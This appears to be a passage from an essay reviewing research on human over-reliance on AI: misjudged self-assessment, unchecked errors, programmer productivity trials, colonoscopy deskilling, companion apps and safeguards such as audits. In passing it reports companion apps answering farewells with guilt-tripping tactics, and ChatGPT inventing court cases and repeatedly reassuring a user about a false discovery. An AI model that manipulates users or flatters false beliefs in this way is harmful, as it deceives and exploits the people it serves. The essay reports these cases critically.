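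The people who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. When participants used AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared. On average they still thought they had done much better than they had, so the change doesn't mean that weak performers had become good judges of their own work. With AI, a person's score depends less on their own skill, so their usual sense of how good they are at logic is a poorer guide to how they scored.

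WBUR (2026) reported that people who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how well they had done. This may be because familiarity with AI makes people trust the results of using it. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them worse at judging their own performance. The finding also concerns people's estimates of their own scores, not whether they caught the AI's errors.

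Self-ratings are a weak measure of skill. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of an AI workshop for students, participants' ratings of their own AI skill did not predict how they managed their use of AI in a science task or how well they did on it. Employers who want to know which staff will catch an AI system's mistakes would learn more by planting some mistakes in its output than by asking staff how skilled they are.

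### When errors are rare and hard to spot

Most of these experiments used AI that was wrong far more often than current models are on similar tasks. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to get the reasoning problems wrong. Three stronger models were often right even on the film questions, which Marcoccia and colleagues had designed to make AI fail, though all three got the hardest question wrong.

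People's doubts about an AI system's answers are less useful when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose someone doubts 80% of wrong answers but also 10% of correct ones. If the system is wrong half the time, about 89% of their doubts are justified. If it is wrong once in 100 answers, only about 1 doubt in 13 is justified, so a person who replaced every doubtful answer with their own would usually be replacing a correct one. An intelligent person might doubt fewer correct answers, but even if they doubted only 2% of them, most of their doubts would be mistaken. When errors are this rare, it is therefore better to look up a doubtful answer than to overrule it.

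Looking things up takes time, however. If a check takes five minutes and 1 answer in 200 is wrong, a person spends nearly 17 hours checking answers for each error they could find. That may be worth doing for doses of a dangerous drug but not for restaurant recommendations, and someone who doesn't check those isn't weak-willed. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

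The second failure becomes more likely in those cases. A pharmacist might believe that she should check every dose, then skip one at the end of a long shift because the last 200 were fine. Skipping a check rarely has consequences, just as punishments were rare in the Sydney game. Reasoning ability makes it easy to see that any single check will probably find nothing, and she can use that fact as an excuse to skip it. Ainslie's drinker can excuse tonight's drink in the same way.

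Intelligence protects less against the first failure when errors are hard to spot. People could catch the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments with a minute of arithmetic. If Ann could solve only 2 in 100 of the problems an AI system gets wrong, and Beth could solve 4, and both still tried half of the problems themselves, Ann would reject 1 wrong answer in 100 and Beth would reject 2. Beth's odds of accepting a wrong answer would be about 0.49 times Ann's, which would still look like strong protection in a published study, but she would accept 98 of the 100 wrong answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

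However, some of the questions that models still get wrong aren't hard for people. All three stronger models missed a question that anyone who had just watched the film could have answered. When a model reasons better than the person it advises, knowledge of the particular case, such as from having examined the patient, may protect that person better than general reasoning ability.

Resistance to wrong advice is hard to test at realistic error rates. Shaw and Nave collected 9,593 answers. If their chatbot had been wrong 1% of the time and participants had consulted it on half the problems, they would have seen only about 50 wrong chatbot answers in total, too few to show who catches such errors. Researchers therefore plant many more errors than people would normally meet. Participants who notice several have good reason to become suspicious, so people who use a reliable system every day may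 be less watchful than these experiments suggest.

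## Reliance on AI in work and daily life

Experiments with planted errors show who accepts a wrong answer during a short test, but they reveal little about people who use AI every day for months and may come to think they depend on it too much. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes over-reliance as typically unintentional, which would make most of it a failure to notice errors rather than akrasia. Researchers who study AI use outside the laboratory rarely measure intelligence or ask people whether they think they should rely on AI less.

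### Workers who don't check

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said that 59% had involved critical thinking, such as checking the AI's answer against another source.

The more confident people were that AI could do a task, the less often they reported thinking critically about it. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with half the odds. Someone who reported thinking critically about 60 of 100 tasks at one level of confidence would report it for about 43 at the next level up. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported thinking critically more often. So did people who generally tended to reflect on their work, a trait that resembles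 need for cognition (about 1.7 times the odds for each standard deviation). Lee and colleagues didn't test ability or include education in their analysis. Self-confidence is a poor substitute for tested ability, since people's ratings of their own intelligence only loosely match their test scores.

Participants also explained why they hadn't thought critically. The most common reason was trust in the AI (83 people), while 55 thought the task was trivial and 44 lacked time. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, which left little time to "ponder over the result". This person seems to have known that checking had some value, but putting the quota first may have been the right decision. Another 58 people found the AI's answers hard to check, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. The survey can't show which workers skipped a check they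 thought they should make, and people who have stopped checking without noticing can't report it.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked people's behavior rather than relying on their own reports. The 199 participants answered six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension logged the websites they visited. Some checked every time and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer they were shown. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but knowledge of chatbots is not a measure of intelligence.

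### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared how programmers thought AI affected their speed with its measured effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

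Experts in economics and machine learning made the same mistake, predicting that AI would reduce the time taken by 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers could have avoided the delay by working without AI, which the rules allowed, but they thought it was saving them time. They were highly skilled and still misjudged their own speed, though the trial didn't compare them with less able people.

That slowdown is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither estimate ruled out a slowdown.

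METR (2026) thinks the estimates are likely a lower bound on the true gain, partly because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Lower pay may explain some of the reluctance, since the rate had fallen from $150 an hour to $50.

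These programmers didn't say that they relied on AI too much, although refusing to work without it looks like dependence. If AI did make them faster, wanting to keep it was sensible. The tools have also improved since then. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much time AI saved overall.

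Speed may also be the wrong measure, because people may use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. A researcher might build an interactive display of data that would have taken far too long by hand. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI. But the programmers were wrong about their own speed, which is a reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

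### Endoscopists with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

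The system was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some of their work without it. In the three months before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced doctors to do better than this. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They didn't measure whether the doctors had noticed any change in themselves.

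Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been more tired or rushed in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, up from 795 in the first. Poland had suspended a screening programme, which left room for more patients from the waiting list. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

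A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps at least 5 millimetres across, so their rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

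| Share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced doctors in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed from Poland's because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors may therefore have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the AI was off, an effect that would fade once they stopped using AI entirely. The Norwegian trial was too small to settle the question,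 since its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%.

Other studies also count against a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but it included only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

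### Companions and emotional dependence

Some people rely on chatbots more for company than for answers. In 2025, Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

Fang and colleagues, from the same collaboration, ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. Neither study tested participants'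 intelligence. People who describe themselves as dependent presumably know something about their situation, but they may not want to change it.

Talking to an AI companion can also relieve loneliness. In experiments by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, it did so about as well as talking to another person. Their later paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of farewells with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they were about to miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. This is an intention–behaviour gap lasting a few minutes, although saying goodbye does not prove that a person thinks they ought to go, and someone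 may stay just to reply to a rude message.

The clearest accounts of wanting to stop using AI come from teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 Reddit posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 and had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Some knew they had a problem and described a cycle of quitting and relapse, along with trouble at school or with friends. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so the posts can't show how common it is. The researchers also didn't measure the teenagers' intelligence.

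### Letting a chatbot decide

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for users who hand over their judgement to it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to search about 1.5 million conversations for cases where Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and severe potential for distorted actions, such as sending a partner a message written entirely by Claude, in about one in 6,000.

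Users often asked for this kind of help and seldom argued with the answer. At the time, they tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. Some who seemed to have sent Claude's words to other people later regretted it, which suggests they came to think they had relied on Claude too much only after doing so had caused harm. The records contain no test scores, and conversations often end before showing what the person did next.

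Able people can also come to believe something false. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had practised for about thirty years. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes.

The New York Times reported in 2025 on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and its answers kept reassuring him. He began to give up the belief when he described his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the idea was almost certainly wrong. Brooks and the lawyer both had doubts, but they checked them with the system that had misled them. Greater reasoning ability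 might have helped them spot the error, but asking someone else would have helped too.

Like the stories of Halsted and Freud, these cases can't show how common the problem is among able people. A lawyer's mistake ends up in court records, while a student's may go unnoticed. Ibrahim and colleagues found a growing number of over-reliance cases in a database of 1,339 AI incidents, but the number of reports also depends on how many people use AI and how closely the press covers it.

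### Is heavy use an addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether anyone is addicted to AI. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (2025), Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that instant, personal answers could lead users from ordinary support into dependence, and call for research on how this happens. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence of the serious harm and loss of control that define an addiction. They object that researchers adapted questionnaires on "ChatGPT addiction" from ones for other addictions, which can make an ordinary activity look like a disorder.

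METR's programmers show why that objection matters. They missed AI when they couldn't use it, and some avoided tasks they might have to do without it. On an addiction questionnaire, those answers might look like craving and withdrawal. But a commuter who refuses to give up a car isn't addicted to driving if the car gets them to work on time. The programmers reported neither serious harm nor loss of control. The teenagers who relapsed after quitting come closer to addiction, especially if their schoolwork or friendships suffered. The term "addiction" may describe a few people without describing heavy users in general.

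Relying on AI can also be reasonable when it is more accurate than the person using it. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this for calculators, which are so reliable that losing speed at mental arithmetic hardly matters. They think language models are different because the models are not yet reliable across everything people use them for, and because people could lose broad abilities, such as critical thinking, that they need to judge the answers. Only the first reason weakens as models improve, but the evidence that people lose broad abilities is so far much thinner than the evidence that they lose narrow skills.

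A fair comparison of colonoscopy with and without AI has to account for any decline in how well doctors detect adenomas unaided. Suppose that AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, roughly the gain in a pooled analysis of trials that Zhou cites, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as happened in Poland. Patients as a whole would then benefit if AI were on for more than about 43% of examinations. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, which was no better than their 28.4% before it arrived. A trial that compared their examinations with AI only with their AI-free examinations from the same period would have found a gain of about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefit in this way, although Zhou thinks it is hard to tell without looking closely at how each trial chose its doctors.

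People have good reason to defer to a more accurate AI system on a tax calculation, but much less reason to do so on a question about what they value. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, for example, no record of past answers can establish that the chatbot is right more often than they are.

### Safeguards that work without vigilance

A reminder to check AI's answers helps only people who are paying attention and willing to act on it. The same is true of the writing tool in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), which shows people how much of the AI's text they have reused. The tool seemed to make four test users more aware of what they were copying, but they could still ignore it.

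Having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's is a stronger safeguard. Lee and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Welzel and Vincent note that such measures often make a tool less pleasant to use, so people may not choose them.

Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied the real-world use of AI in breast screening in Germany. Of the 463,094 women in the study, more than half had their scans read with AI support. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The comparison wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. The system also labelled some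 scans as normal in advance, so the radiologist's first opinion was not always independent of the AI. The alerts protect patients more when a radiologist misses a cancer than when a radiologist trusts a wrong answer from the AI.

Another approach is to have someone else check the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to study what happened when programmers adopted AI tools. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out whole tasks, colleagues took longer to review code, left more comments and sent a larger share of it back for revision. The reviewers seem to have caught some problems that programmers using AI had let through or left for them to find. The extra reviewing also took up part of the time that AI had saved. The records can't show how many errors the reviewers missed, and reviewers who rely on AI themselves may miss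 the same ones.

The AI system at the Polish centres switched off automatically on some days, so doctors there regularly practised without it, but their detection on those days still fell. Perhaps, to preserve their skill, doctors need longer periods without AI, as in Norway, or need to know that someone is measuring their unaided work.

Audits can provide that measurement, and like the drug tests in monitoring programmes for doctors, they don't depend on people noticing their own lapses. Zhou's unit at Stanford tracks each doctor's detection rate and examination time, and tries to help those with low rates. The unit also tested an AI system for three months, found no significant improvement (detection was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without), and didn't keep it.

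This requires enough data, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's work, an auditor would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and as many from after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI arrived. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to do 800, whereas all 19 together did nearly that many in those three months. A clinic can therefore learn from an audit fairly quickly that its doctors are relying too much on AI, but it may take years to learn which ones.
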